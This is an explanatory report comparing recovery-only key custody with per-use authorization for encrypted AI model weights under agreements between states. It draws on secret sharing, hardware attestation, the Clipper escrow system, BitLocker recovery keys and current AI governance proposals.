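# Recovery-only key custody versus per-use authorization of restricted AI models

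## Encrypted AI models, their keys and the two kinds of custodian

Under key custody, the organisation running an AI model keeps it encrypted, while outside parties hold some or all of the secret numbers that unlock it. Researchers have proposed it mostly for agreements between states, where several governments have a stake in a powerful model and none of them wants another to use it alone. No group of states does this yet. Governments and engineers have faced similar choices over the controls on nuclear weapons and the root key of the internet's address system.

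A state considering such an agreement needs to know whether it will depend on the outside key holders every day or only when something has gone wrong. Key holders needed only when something has gone wrong are a kind of insurance, but if the state needs them every day, they can veto its use of the model.

A restricted model is one whose use is limited by an agreement between states or a similar binding rule. The operator is the state, company or laboratory that has the model on its own machines and wants to run it. A custodian is an outside party that holds a key, a share of a key or the power to approve use, alone or in a group.

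### Weights, keys and sealed hardware

The thing to protect is the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that a computer combines with an input to get an answer. Anyone who has the weights and enough suitable chips can run the model or retrain it to remove its safeguards. The weights are stored as a large file. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), a survey of ways for states to check each other's compliance, gives the example of Meta's Llama 3.1, whose 405 billion weights at 16 bits each take up roughly 810 gigabytes.

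Encryption scrambles that file using a secret number, the data key. The data key is tiny compared with the file, typically 256 bits (32 bytes), but there are far too many possible keys for anyone to try them all. Anyone who has both the file and the data key has the model permanently, because a custodian can't take back a key that someone has already copied.

A wrapping key is a second key that encrypts the data key. To give another machine access, the owner encrypts the 32-byte data key under that machine's wrapping key and does not have to re-encrypt the 810-gigabyte model. The wrapping key is often one half of a pair. Anyone can encrypt with the public half, but only the holder of the private half can decrypt.

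*Tessera* (2026), a design for AI chips in devices outside data centres, uses both kinds of key. The developer picks a random 256-bit data key for each model and encrypts the weights with it. The developer then encrypts the data key and a fingerprint of the one application that may use it under the chip's public key. The matching private key is stored in fuses inside the chip, where only an isolated security unit can reach it. When the application starts, this unit recovers the data key and checks the application against the fingerprint. If they match, the unit passes the key straight to the decryption circuit, so the main processor never handles it.

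Secure hardware is a processor or sealed device whose owner cannot read the keys or weights inside it. It matters here because encryption alone protects a model only in storage. A chip needs decrypted weights to run the model, and an operator who can read them at that moment can keep a copy and use it even if a custodian later refuses access.

Attestation is a statement, signed by secure hardware, that identifies the hardware and the software it runs. A remote key holder can use it to check a machine before sending it anything. Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre AI chip, already has the basic parts. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), citing a report by the research organisation RAND, lists these as keys that the manufacturer fuses into the chip, a start-up check on the chip's internal software, and remote attestation.

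*A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a complete exchange of this kind. The standard, Weight Custody Manifest, comes from OPAQUE, a company that runs AI workloads inside isolated hardware. A machine that wants to run a model first asks a key broker, a server that gives out keys, for a single-use challenge. The machine's hardware then produces an attestation that links the challenge, a measurement of the software now running and a key for the reply. The broker checks that the signatures are valid, that nobody has revoked the certificates behind them and that the attestation is fresh. Without the single-use challenge, an operator could replay an old attestation from a machine that has since changed. If everything matches, the broker sends the decryption key in a form that only this launch of this software can open.

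The weak point is the chip's signing key. An attacker who extracts it can sign false statements that pass every check, and Pogorelec notes that physical attacks on such chips are well documented. This weakness matters more for treaties than for commerce, because the likely attacker under a treaty is a state with the chips in its own building and plenty of time. In *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) looked at the best sealed enclosures on the market, which wipe their secrets when sensors detect an intrusion. They found it unclear whether a state could defeat these enclosures, or how much doing so would cost per device.

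### Splitting a key among several custodians

A group of states is unlikely to want one member to hold the only outside key. The usual solution is a k-of-n threshold, which lets the custodians act only if at least k of the n cooperate. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard method in 1979, and it requires only school algebra.

Take three custodians, any two of whom should be enough, and let the secret be 5. (A real 256-bit key is a number of up to 78 digits.) Whoever sets up the scheme picks a random number, here 3, and forms the line

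f(x) = 5 + 3x modulo 17

where "modulo 17" means keeping only the remainder after division by 17. The first custodian receives f(1) = 8, the second f(2) = 11 and the third f(3) = 14. The secret is the value of the line at x = 0, and nobody receives that point.

Two points determine a line. The first two custodians can calculate that the line rises by 11 − 8 = 3 at each step, so its value one step before 8 is 5. They can also calculate this directly as 2×8 − 11 = 5. The second and third custodians get the same value from 3×11 − 2×14.

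One custodian alone learns nothing about the secret. The first custodian holds an 8, and every possible secret from 0 to 16 fits that 8 with exactly one slope. A secret of 6 fits with slope 2, and a secret of 12 fits with slope 13, since 12 + 13 = 25 leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 17. The slope was chosen at random, so all 17 secrets remain equally likely, and a faster computer wouldn't help. For larger thresholds, the line becomes a curve with more random coefficients, such as a parabola for a 3-of-n scheme.

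The choice of k also determines how many custodians it takes to block access to the key. In a k-of-n scheme, the key cannot be reconstructed if n − k + 1 shares are lost or withheld. In a 2-of-3 scheme that threshold is two shares, so the key survives the loss of one.

When the first two custodians combine their shares, whoever does the sum learns that the secret is 5. If that is the operator, it can use the secret again without asking the custodians. Requiring their consent for each use takes an additional safeguard, such as secure hardware that discards the key after each use or a protocol in which custodians apply their shares without revealing them.

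### What happens if every custodian goes silent

If all the custodians stopped signing anything or sending key shares tonight, would an ordinary run of the model still go ahead tomorrow morning?

Under recovery-only custody, the operator has its own working access to the model, and the custodians' keys are needed only to restore access after a loss or in a defined emergency. Under per-use authorization, the operator must ask the custodians to permit a particular use by sending them an authorization request, and the model stays locked until enough of them agree.

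Counting the routes to the data key is a better test than asking who holds keys, because the same custodians with the same 2-of-3 scheme could serve either arrangement. In recovery-only custody, the owner wraps the data key twice, once for the operator's own hardware and once for the custodians, whereas in per-use authorization the only route is through the custodians. An agreement could fully specify the member states, the threshold and the encryption method but omit whether the operator has its own copy of the data key, which would almost entirely determine how much power the custodians have.

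The test also distinguishes custody from kill switches. A model with a kill switch keeps running if the holder does nothing, whereas a model under per-use authorization cannot be used until the holder approves.

When a custodian stops issuing approvals, how soon the model stops running depends on how much activity each approval covers (its granularity). If an approval covers a single job, the next job fails, but if it covers loading the model into memory, a model that is already loaded keeps running until someone restarts it. An approval can also last until a set date, and until then the operator has some of the independence that recovery-only custody provides.

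### Whether the AI proposals ask for consent once or every time

Few proposals deal with AI, and most of those give custody only a paragraph or two. They were written to address different concerns, and the silence test does not sort them very neatly.

The proposal closest to custody by a group of states is Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). Forethought, a research organisation, defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. It proposes a project modelled on Intelsat, the intergovernmental satellite organisation, with nine founding members: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. If technically feasible, the project would encrypt the model's weights and distribute parts to all nine. Decryption would need the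 agreement of two-thirds of the members, or six of the nine, so any four could block it. The United States would have 52% of the votes and half the data centres, but it would still need five other members to agree before it could decrypt the model.

Forethought does not say whether the six agree once or for every run, and its other provisions support different readings. Deployment is on its list of major decisions, which need two-thirds of the founding members, and that suggests one approval per deployment. But the stated purpose is to guard against American defection, for instance a takeover of the data centres after the project has created AGI. By then the model would presumably be running there. If the six had consented only once, the country seizing the buildings might find everything it needed inside, and the partners would have nothing left to withhold. Guarding against this seems to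 require repeated consent, or at least hardware that loses the key during a takeover. The plan also includes kill switches for the leadership of every founding member, which would give the partners some protection if the switches worked in a seized building.

It would be unfair to read the note's wording too strictly, because its introduction presents it as work in progress that is almost certainly wrong in its specifics, and the draft treaty in its appendix has no clause on keys. The word "parts" is also ambiguous. If a file were simply cut into nine pieces, all nine members would be needed to rebuild it. A two-thirds rule therefore implies either a split key, with the encrypted file stored anywhere, or a file stored with enough redundancy that six parts can rebuild it.

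A different line of proposals, called model locking, begins with Petrie and colleagues. Their design, flexHEG (short for "flexible hardware-enabled guarantee"), puts each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that controls what goes in and out. That processor could block weights from leaving unless they were encrypted for other chips of the same kind. It could also hold up a transfer, a deployment or further training until another party sends a signed confirmation. The other party confirms only that it has received certain information, such as safety test results, and does not have to approve of the results. The successor report, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), again lists encryption of weights that leave a device, possibly so that only specific other devices can decrypt them.

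Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) turn that receipt into a requirement for consent in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance: Building the Pause Button*. Chips encrypt the weights during training, and a central or multilateral body controls the keys for using the model anywhere else. They mention that more advanced schemes might require several parties to authorise a release jointly. The body approves deployment or transfer, not each run. The laboratory that trained the model can still test and run it internally, and Al Ramiah and colleagues are clear that locking does nothing against misuse by that laboratory.

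If the key-issuing body stopped issuing keys, the laboratory's own runs would continue but new releases would stop. The keys control release rather than recovery, so this isn't recovery-only custody. It is per-use authorization only in the very coarse sense that a whole deployment is one "use". Because the keys don't control use inside the laboratory, they don't address a state's worry about what a rival does with a model there.

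Scher and Thiergart describe a scheme without a custodian. The developer encrypts the weights under the public keys of specific chips, and only those chips can run the model. Any consent is given when the chips are chosen, and the model can keep running without further approval. The aim is to know where the model can run, so that inspectors can find those chips and watch them. Scher and Thiergart expect the scheme to fail against physical attacks that extract a chip's private key, unless manufacturers harden the chips considerably.

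Their survey also includes a method that requires an outside party for every run, by splitting the model itself between two parties rather than by approving keys. An operator might hold most of the weights while an internationally monitored data centre holds a small but essential portion, perhaps one layer, and carries out that part of the calculation. If the data centre stopped responding, the model would stop almost at once. Scher and Thiergart estimate that this method is one to five years away. It works only if the operator cannot reconstruct the missing portion or train a substitute that behaves the same way.

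None of these documents describes recovery-only custody or a system in which states approve each run by releasing or applying keys. Where they mention outside consent, it is mostly consent to a release or a deployment. People who cite these proposals as plans for a standing international veto are inferring something the documents don't state, though the inference is reasonable in Forethought's case.

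### The position in December 2026

As of early December 2026, no public agreement between states has placed the keys to an AI model with outside custodians, for recovery or for daily use. Government.nl's text of the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which nine governments and nine companies signed on 9 November, covers evaluation, incident reporting and independent oversight. Developers promise mechanisms to shut down model operations, but only those "within their control", and the declaration gives no outside party a key. Canada, Japan, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, four of Forethought's nine proposed founders, signed it, but the United States did not. The accord that President Trump and six AI companies signed in September is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super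 Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

The hardware is not ready either. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, proposes a "secure weight module", a device that would keep a model's weights in hardware custody. It suggests that such devices could support verification between several states, but warns that hardware custody alone would not be a complete solution.

Commercial practice is somewhat ahead of diplomacy. OPAQUE's standard already ties the release of a key to each launch of a model, which amounts to per-use authorization, with each launch counting as one use. The company that built the model sets the conditions, to protect its property from its customers. In principle, a group of states could run the broker instead, since the checks would be the same. OPAQUE reports running the exchange on an Nvidia H100 and on AMD and Intel servers. The version that outsiders can try is much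 more limited. According to Pogorelec, it runs the broker and the model's side in a single ordinary program, with synthetic evidence and a placeholder for the key.

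## How recovery-only custody works

Designers of encrypted telephones and laptops have already worked out most of the procedure for recovery-only custody.

Recovery-only custody starts with an operator who can run the model. The operator keeps a working data key in its own secure hardware. It encrypts a second copy of the data key under a recovery key, which is a wrapping key with no other purpose, and splits the recovery key among the custodians with a k-of-n threshold. It then destroys its own copy of the recovery key, because keeping it would only add a theft risk. A copy of the encrypted model must also be stored at one or more distant sites, since a fire that ruins the operator's hardware could also destroy the only copy.

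After that, the custodians may have nothing to do for years. The agreement has to define which events justify a claim (failed hardware, a lost data key, perhaps the collapse of the operator's government) and who may make one. When a claim arrives, the custodians check it, and at least k of them contribute their shares to rebuild the recovery key. The recovery key unwraps the data key, the data key decrypts the file, and the model runs on new hardware. Whoever combined the shares could have copied the keys, so the operator picks new ones, encrypts the weights again and issues new shares.

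*A Taxonomy for Key Escrow Encryption Systems* (Denning and Branstad, 1996) compared 29 products and proposals and listed four services that custodians can provide, which differ in what the claimant receives. Custodians can release the recovery key, or a derived key that opens only data from a certain period. They can also use the recovery key themselves and release only the data key. Or each custodian can decrypt a "piece" with its own share, and the claimant combines the pieces, so nobody ever assembles the recovery key. The last two options protect the recovery key for future recoveries. None of the four limits what a claimant does with an AI model after decrypting it.

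### The Clipper chip's two escrow agents

The US government built a complete system of this kind in the 1990s. It announced the Clipper chip, a device for encrypting telephone calls, in April 1993 and adopted it as a voluntary standard in February 1994. The *Escrowed Encryption Standard* (1994) from NIST, the US standards agency, uses "escrow" in the dictionary sense, in which a third person holds something and delivers it only when a condition is met. For Clipper, the condition was legal authority for a wiretap.

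*Key Escrowing Today* (Denning and Smid, September 1994) gives the fullest account. Smid managed the programme and Denning had reviewed it for the government. Each chip had an identity number and its own 80-bit key. A computer in a guarded room generated the key and split it into two components, both of which were needed to rebuild it. The two "escrow agents", NIST and an office of the Treasury, each received one component. Officers from both agents had to be in the room, and if one stepped out, everyone left and locked the door. Each agent took away four copies of its component on floppy disks and divided them between a main and a backup store, in safes that took two people to open.

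During a call, the two telephones agreed on a new session key. Each chip also sent a 128-bit field containing the session key (encrypted under the chip's own key), the chip's identity number and a 16-bit checksum. The chip encrypted the whole field under a "family key" common to all the chips. Police who wanted to listen had to send both agents a certificate naming the agency, the legal authority, the duration, the chip and the serial number of the machine that would do the decrypting, and a government attorney had to confirm it. Officers then carried the disks to the monitoring site and loaded them into that machine, the Decrypt Processor, which combined the key components internally. The police had to erase the key by the end of the authorised period and confirm to the agents that they had done so.

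Ordinary calls went through without the agents, so this was recovery-only custody. The agents held the keys for the police, so unlike a backup, the arrangement did nothing for the telephone's owner. When Denning and Smid wrote, the agents had not released any operational key. NIST withdrew the standard as obsolete in 2015.

Seven federal organisations, 19 industry organisations and 213 individuals complained that NIST had proposed the standard without giving details of the escrow system, according to the Federal Register (1994), the government's official journal. One complaint was that nobody knew who the escrow agents would be. An AI agreement that set a threshold but did not name the custodians would deserve the same complaint.

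### Checking what the operator has deposited

An operator that wants insurance for itself has good reason to make a usable deposit. That incentive weakens if the deposit is meant to protect its partners, for instance by letting them restore the model after the operator's government has broken the agreement. The operator could then hand over key shares that don't combine correctly, wrap the wrong key or seal a useless file, and the custodians might not find out until they needed the model.

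The shares are the easiest part to check. Denning and Branstad mention verifiable secret sharing, which lets custodians test their shares without learning the key. In the earlier example the line f(x) = 5 + 3x modulo 17 gave three custodians the shares 8, 11 and 14. Under a method that the cryptographer Paul Feldman published in 1987, the operator also publishes 13⁵ and 13³ modulo 103, which are 81 and 34. (The powers of 13 modulo 103 repeat every 17 steps, which matches the arithmetic of the shares.)

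The first custodian raises 13 to the power of its share and gets 13⁸ = 76 modulo 103. It then multiplies the published numbers, 81 and 34, to get 2,754, which is also 76 modulo 103. The results match because multiplying powers adds their exponents, and 5 + 3 = 8. The second custodian multiplies by 34 twice because its share lies two steps along the line, and both of its results are 9. If the operator had sent the first custodian a 9 instead of an 8, its first result would have been 61 instead of 76, and it would have known that something was wrong.

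With numbers this small, anyone can work out that 81 is 13⁵ and find the secret. With numbers as large as those used in real systems, nobody has a practical way to do that on an ordinary computer. In some encryption systems, the first published number can also serve as the public half of the recovery key, so the same test checks that the shares belong to the key the operator used to wrap the data key.

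The custodians still need to know that the operator wrapped the right data key. Anyone who knows the data key can check this by redoing the wrapping and comparing the results. Denning and Branstad describe this check for the receiver of an encrypted message. For an AI model, the operator's secure hardware could run the check each time it loaded the weights and attest to the result.

Such a check must be too long to guess. Clipper's checksum had 16 bits, and the cryptographer Matt Blaze found that a user could keep submitting fake fields to a prototype card until one passed. That took about 65,000 attempts on average, or 42 minutes by Denning and Smid's account. The receiving chip would then accept the message, but the police could not decrypt it. This was too slow for live telephone calls, and the designers planned a counter that would lock the card after too many failures. A modern 256-bit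 check would rule out guessing.

Custodians can check the deposited file with a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint. Nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same fingerprint. If the operator commits to the hashes of the encrypted file and of the decrypted weights on the day of deposit, custodians can later detect any substitution. But the operator could still deposit last year's model with a valid hash. To detect that, the hardware that runs the model every day would have to attest to the hash of the weights it loads, and the custodians would compare it with the hash of the deposited weights.

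Every new version of the model needs a new deposit. BitLocker, the disk encryption in Windows, presents a similar problem on a smaller scale, since it can lock people out of their own laptops. Microsoft's *Manage BitLocker recovery keys and user self-service options* advises organisations to make each device store its recovery information before encryption starts. An agreement could likewise stop the hardware from loading new weights until the custodians had acknowledged a deposit. However, custodians could then keep the operator on its current version by withholding their acknowledgement.

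A test recovery checks everything together. Custodians combine k shares in a sealed machine, which decrypts the file, checks its hash, runs a few prompts whose answers the operator has recorded, and then wipes itself. The model's size is not an obstacle, since a machine that reads a gigabyte per second can read an 810-gigabyte model in under 15 minutes. But each test brings the key and the model together in one more place, so it seems sensible to rehearse often with a dummy model under a separate key and open the real deposit rarely.

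### Lost shares and drills

In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), the professional body of academic cryptographers, could not read the result of its election. Three trustees each held part of the decryption key, and one of them had lost their part, Schneier reports in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*. The association had required all three parts so that no two trustees could collude to read the votes. It decided to repeat the election with a 2-of-3 threshold.

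Losses like this accumulate if nobody looks for them. Suppose each custodian has a 5% chance per year of losing its share, independently of the others. (The figure is only an illustration.) The chance that a claim then fails for lack of shares is:

| Threshold | One year after the last check | Ten years after the last check |
|---|---|---|
| 3-of-3 | 14% | 79% |
| 2-of-3 | 0.7% | 35% |
| 6-of-9 | 0.06% | 52% |

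Requiring six of nine shares follows the two-thirds rule that Forethought proposed for its international project. This is far safer than 2-of-3 with yearly checks, but less safe after ten years of neglect. Unlike the cryptographers, an operator in recovery-only custody can make a fresh deposit even if every share is lost, as long as its own key still works and it discovers the loss in a drill before a disaster.

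Real losses are unlikely to be independent. Custodians who bought the same device in the same year may all see it fail, or find that nobody makes the reader any more. Election trustees typically all use identical software and often "just push the buttons they are told to", according to an abstract that IACR (2024) posted. A drill that tests only the equipment would miss that habit of following instructions, so custodians should sometimes receive a bogus claim to see whether anyone turns it down.

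Institutions that hold keys also change over time. In *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption*, Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (1997) point out that a key-holding company might relax its security, go bankrupt or sell itself to a competitor, and would still be able to decrypt. A state that holds a share of a key can have a coup, or leave the agreement and keep its share.

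Custodians can replace their shares without changing the secret. They add a line that is zero at x = 0, such as 6x, to the old one. The shares 8, 11 and 14 become 14, 6 and 15 modulo 17, and any two of them still give 5. If the first custodian leaves with its old share of 8, combining it with the second custodian's new share of 6 gives 2×8 − 6 = 10 instead of 5. This handles one departure from a 2-of-3 group, but two departing custodians who kept their old shares can still rebuild the recovery key. The operator would then need a new recovery key and a new data key. Even these would not protect an old copy of the encrypted file if the departing custodians had taken it along with the old wrapped key.

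### What k custodians can do without the operator

The recovery-only rule is a promise by the custodians that the cryptography does not enforce. Any k custodians who obtain the encrypted file and the wrapped data key can open the model without the operator's help or knowledge, even when nothing has been lost. With ordinary secret sharing, they also leave no trace of who took part, because every pair in a 2-of-3 scheme recovers the same secret.

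The operator can make the file hard for the custodians to get by storing it with someone who holds no shares. This helps, but a useful backup has to exist in several places, and the custodians may be states with intelligence services.

In a recent case, BitLocker recovery keys opened data for someone other than its owner. BitLocker normally unlocks a disk by itself. When it can't, the owner needs a 48-digit recovery key, which Windows usually backs up automatically to the owner's Microsoft account or employer, according to Microsoft's *Back Up Your BitLocker Recovery Key*. In January 2026 Forbes reported that Microsoft had given the FBI the recovery keys to three laptops seized in an investigation of unemployment-benefit fraud in Guam. Court records date the handover to 10 February 2025, and it was the first known case of its kind, according to Gizmodo's *Microsoft Reportedly Turned Over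 BitLocker Encryption Keys to the FBI*. Microsoft told Forbes that it gets about 20 such requests a year and can't comply when the key isn't in its cloud.

The FBI had the disks but probably could not have read them without the keys deposited with Microsoft. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Shared BitLocker Keys With FBI, Raising Privacy Fears* (2026) quotes a 2025 court document in which a forensic expert at ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, admitted that the agency had no tools to break into BitLocker devices. O'Connor's *Guam PUA fraud case* reports that the government had finished reviewing data from all three drives by 30 January 2026.

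Microsoft was obeying a valid warrant, so this wasn't an abuse of the system. The case is a concern for AI custody because custodians have duties besides those in the custody agreement. Microsoft's *BitLocker recovery process* gives helpdesks a template whose first step is to verify that the person asking is the device's authorised user, but the FBI's warrant didn't depend on that check. A company or research institute holding a share of an AI model's key could get a similar order from its own government. If the key were split across countries, k governments would have to want it, which is much better protection than three people in Guam had. However, a government that is itself a custodian needs no warrant for its own share.

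Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, pointed out a different risk, that anyone who broke into Microsoft's cloud or forged a plausible police request could get the same keys. This risk applies directly to AI custody.

### Secure hardware, compulsory delay and a public log

The sharing scheme can do a little to turn the promise into a constraint. Denning and Branstad note that a key can be split so that only chosen combinations of agents can restore it. An agreement might let any two custodians restore the key with the operator after an ordinary loss, but require all five if the operator is missing. More custodians would then have to collude, though enough of them still could.

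Restoring the model only into attested secure hardware adds protection, but how much depends on whether custodians can break the rule. If they only promise to send their shares to an approved machine, a false claimant cannot leave with the key, but k dishonest custodians can still pool their shares and recover it themselves. To prevent this, the operator has to encrypt the data key for the approved machine and then wrap the result under the recovery key. Custodians who pooled their shares would then get a package that only that machine could open.

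Clipper's design similarly kept the two escrow agents from decoding a call by themselves. The agents' key components stayed encrypted until they were inside a Decrypt Processor, which the agents did not have. The session key was also encrypted with the family key, and other officials held the two halves of that key.

A sealed machine in a custodian's building is exposed to the physical attacks that Petrie and colleagues could not rule out. Recovery also tends to follow a disaster, which may have destroyed the approved machine too, so there must be several machines in different places, and each is another target. A group of k custodians with access to one machine could still run the model on it, even if they couldn't extract the weights.

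A compulsory delay of, say, two weeks between a claim and the release of the key would give an operator who had lost nothing time to object. Clipper's designers instead wanted police to be able to decrypt within two hours of presenting a valid certificate, and by 1997 US rules required recovery agents to respond within two hours, day or night. Abelson and colleagues thought this speed incompatible with careful scrutiny, because an agent with doubts might have no time to resolve them. A model's custodians could act more slowly if the claim concerned a broken data centre, but perhaps not in a war.

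Custodians who mean to cheat will ignore a treaty's two-week waiting period, so the delay has to be enforced some other way. A clock inside the sealed machine could enforce it. So could a mathematical puzzle that takes a long chain of calculations, each dependent on the one before, although a faster computer would finish it sooner. Custodians could also start such a puzzle in secret, months early, and have the answer before anyone knew of a claim.

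To prevent secrecy, each claim would go into a public log that nobody can alter, and the operator would watch it. Clipper had logs, but the agents kept them in safes for the Justice Department to audit. Denning and Smid concede that logging only detects misuse after the fact, though they consider it a strong deterrent. That may be enough for a wiretap, because the authorities can still discipline the officials and stop the tap, but they can't undo the copying of a model. Logging the opening of a model is therefore much less useful than logging the claim two weeks earlier.

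A delay and a log constrain dishonest custodians only if the sealed machine enforces both, by staying locked until a claim has been in the log for the full period without an objection. Without that machine, the delay and log still help against impostors and careless custodians, but k determined custodians can ignore them. Relying on the machine means that anyone who can break into its hardware or secretly alter its design gains the power that the custodians gave up. No AI proposal has yet specified such a machine.

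### Which objections from the 1990s apply to a handful of models

The American government justified key escrow as a way to fight crime. Denning and Smid described court-authorised interception as essential against organised crime and terrorism, and feared that strong encryption would end it. Denning (1996) added in *Encrypting the Global Information Infrastructure* that archived keys would help owners who had lost theirs. To encourage escrow, the government offered in August 1995 to make it easier to export encryption software with keys of up to 64 bits if approved agents held the keys, according to a discussion paper circulated by Roback (1995) in *NIST Key Escrow Papers*. By the end of 1996, the Commerce Department envisioned a worldwide infrastructure of escrowed keys.

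Abelson and colleagues, eleven cryptographers and computer scientists, responded to this case in May 1997. They set aside the ethics of surveillance and asked what it would take to give governments fast, secret access to nearly all encrypted data. They concluded that any such system would be less secure and more expensive than encryption without that access, and that nobody knew how to build one on the scale required.

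That conclusion depended largely on scale. They counted over 800 encryption products and over 17,000 American law enforcement agencies that might ask for keys, and they expected 100 million internet users by 2000 and hundreds of billions of session keys. A recovery agent would have to recognise a genuine request from any of those agencies within two hours. If nine states guarded a few models, their officials would know each other by name. Splitting a key at least doubles the agents' costs, which is serious for a mass-market product but trivial compared with the cost of a frontier model.

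Another group of objections concerned telephone calls and messages. Two telephones can destroy the session key when a call ends so that nobody can ever decrypt the call, and escrow removes that protection. A model, by contrast, is stored data that its operator intends to keep. Abelson and colleagues accept that key recovery can be useful for stored data that the owner could not reproduce, although they list alternatives, such as careful backups. In *Commercial Key Escrow* (1995), Walker, Lipner and colleagues also thought the idea attractive to anyone afraid of losing keys, but they judged that Clipper had too many problems to appeal to the public.

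Abelson and colleagues' objection to secrecy applies to a custody system only if its designers choose to keep access secret. The police wanted access without the owner's knowledge, which removed the owner's chance to notice misuse. The 1997 report calls this chance "the first line of defense against misuse", and a public log would restore it.

Their other warnings don't depend on numbers. A recovery key adds a second way into something that had only one. Insiders can abuse it for ideology or money, or because they are being blackmailed. Abelson and colleagues thought this risk was greater in international schemes, where a national agency might use its access to help its own country's companies. Stored keys also attract thieves. With only a handful of models, each key is worth far more than the key to one person's email, and the likely thieves are governments.

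"The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption" reported in 1997 that most recovery systems proposed by then, including those designed by the US National Security Agency, had weaknesses that were found only after the first implementation. Blaze found Clipper's because he had a prototype card to experiment with. This problem would probably be worse for a custody system built for five secret models, because far fewer outsiders would ever handle it and a flaw could go unnoticed until someone exploited it.

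## How authorization of each use works

Engineers have worked out three ways to enforce per-use authorization. Custodians can send a key to secure hardware, which then runs the model until someone unloads it. They can instead sign a token for each input, or keep a small part of the model and run that part themselves every time the model is used.

In each case, an encrypted, locked or incomplete model is stored on the operator's machines. The cases differ mainly in how much the operator can do once the custodians agree.

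### Sending the key to secure hardware

AIGovTool, a prototype from 2023, went through the whole cycle of approval, use and refusal on a small scale. Mithril Security, a startup specialising in secure hardware, built it with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI. Mithril Security's *Technical collaboration with the Future of Life Institute* describes an "AI custodian" that owns a valuable model and an "AI borrower" that wants to run it on its own premises. The borrower is the operator, and the custodian doesn't trust it with the weights. The exchange goes as follows:

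1. The custodian ships a server with an enclave, an isolated area of an Intel processor whose memory the operator cannot read. There is no model in it yet.
2. The custodian starts its own server and sets a budget, the number of queries that the operator's users may make.
3. The enclave contacts the custodian's server and sends an attestation. The custodian checks that the right software is running and that the memory is isolated, and the two machines agree on an encryption key.
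4. The custodian sends the model, encrypted so that only the enclave can open it.
5. A user sends a query. If there is budget left, the enclave runs the model and returns the answer.
6. When the budget runs out, the enclave asks the custodian to extend it. The custodian agrees or refuses, and after a refusal the user gets no more answers.
7. The custodian can shut down its own server at any time, and every later query fails.

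The off-switch in step 7 takes effect whenever the custodian's server doesn't respond. The enclave checks with that server before each query, so a power cut at the custodian's end would stop the model, just as a decision to stop it would.

AIGovTool also combines approval of a query budget with approval of each query. The custodian decides on the budget, and software in the enclave then only has to count each query against it. The custodian never judges individual queries.

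The demonstration ran COVIDNet, a network that looks for signs of COVID-19 in chest X-rays and is tiny compared with a modern language model. It used Intel's SGX enclaves on an ordinary processor without AI chips. The Future of Life Institute's *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (2023) calls the prototype "not necessarily deployable as is", because of its speed and because some hardware attacks still needed countermeasures. It also describes a scenario in which the United States leases advanced models to allies this way. The prototype's only custodian was the model's owner, so it didn't test custody by a group of states.

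Sending all 810 gigabytes of weights in step 4 would be slow. The custodian can instead leave the encrypted file with the operator and send only the 32-byte data key, as in OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest format. In the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, Imran Siddique, OPAQUE's chief platform officer, describes the manifest as a file that identifies the weights and lists the fingerprints of the software allowed to run them. Both the model's builder and the custodian sign it. In an agreement between states, this would let the laboratory and the custodians each veto any change to that software, including a routine update.

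Siddique ran a small example with two requests. The first reported the approved software, and the broker released a placeholder key. The second reported a modified version, and the broker refused because the fingerprint wasn't on the list. The broker had to be set up in advance to trust a particular manifest. Otherwise an operator could write its own manifest, sign it with its own keys and present it with the request.

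After a key release, the operator can give the running model any input the approved software accepts. The custodians check the machine and the program before any prompts are sent. The operator should not be able to look inside the model as it runs. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* explains that secure hardware turns off debugging features, such as breakpoints and traces, that would let someone watch or alter the calculation. The paper covers only running models, not insecure backups of the weights elsewhere. NVIDIA's *Required Capabilities* adds that model keys must stay out of any storage the host machine can read.

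A matching fingerprint proves which program is running but doesn't show that the program is safe. Siddique points out that if the approved software has a function for exporting the weights, the attested copy has it too. The custodians therefore need to read the code before they sign the manifest, which is probably their most skilled job under key release.

OPAQUE's format also requires the hardware to renew its permission on a schedule. If it misses a renewal, it has to stop answering and wipe the key. This requires a clock the operator cannot turn back. Siddique concedes that a line of code recording the wipe doesn't prove that the key is gone from memory. OPAQUE's public test suite wouldn't prove this either. Pogorelec reports that its 91 checks use synthetic certificates and skip the cryptographic verification of AI chips, so passing them shows only that the logic works as written.

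### Using key shares without assembling the key

AIGovTool and OPAQUE's broker each rely on one server to answer authorization requests. A group of states would want several servers. With ordinary secret sharing, someone has to reassemble the custodians' key before using it. That may be tolerable once in ten years, but per-use authorization could require it many times a day, and each time would be a chance to copy the key.

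Threshold decryption avoids this, because each custodian applies its own share to the wrapped data key and returns only a partial result. The cryptographers Yvo Desmedt and Yair Frankel published a method in 1989 that works with the numbers from the earlier example. Three custodians hold the shares 8, 11 and 14 of the secret 5, and their public key is 13⁵ = 81 modulo 103.

Suppose the data key is 93. To wrap it, the model's owner picks a random number, here 6, and calculates 13⁶ = 23 and 81⁶ = 79, both modulo 103. The owner multiplies the data key by the mask, 79, to get 93 × 79 = 34 modulo 103. The owner then stores 23 and 34 with the encrypted model and destroys the 6 and the mask.

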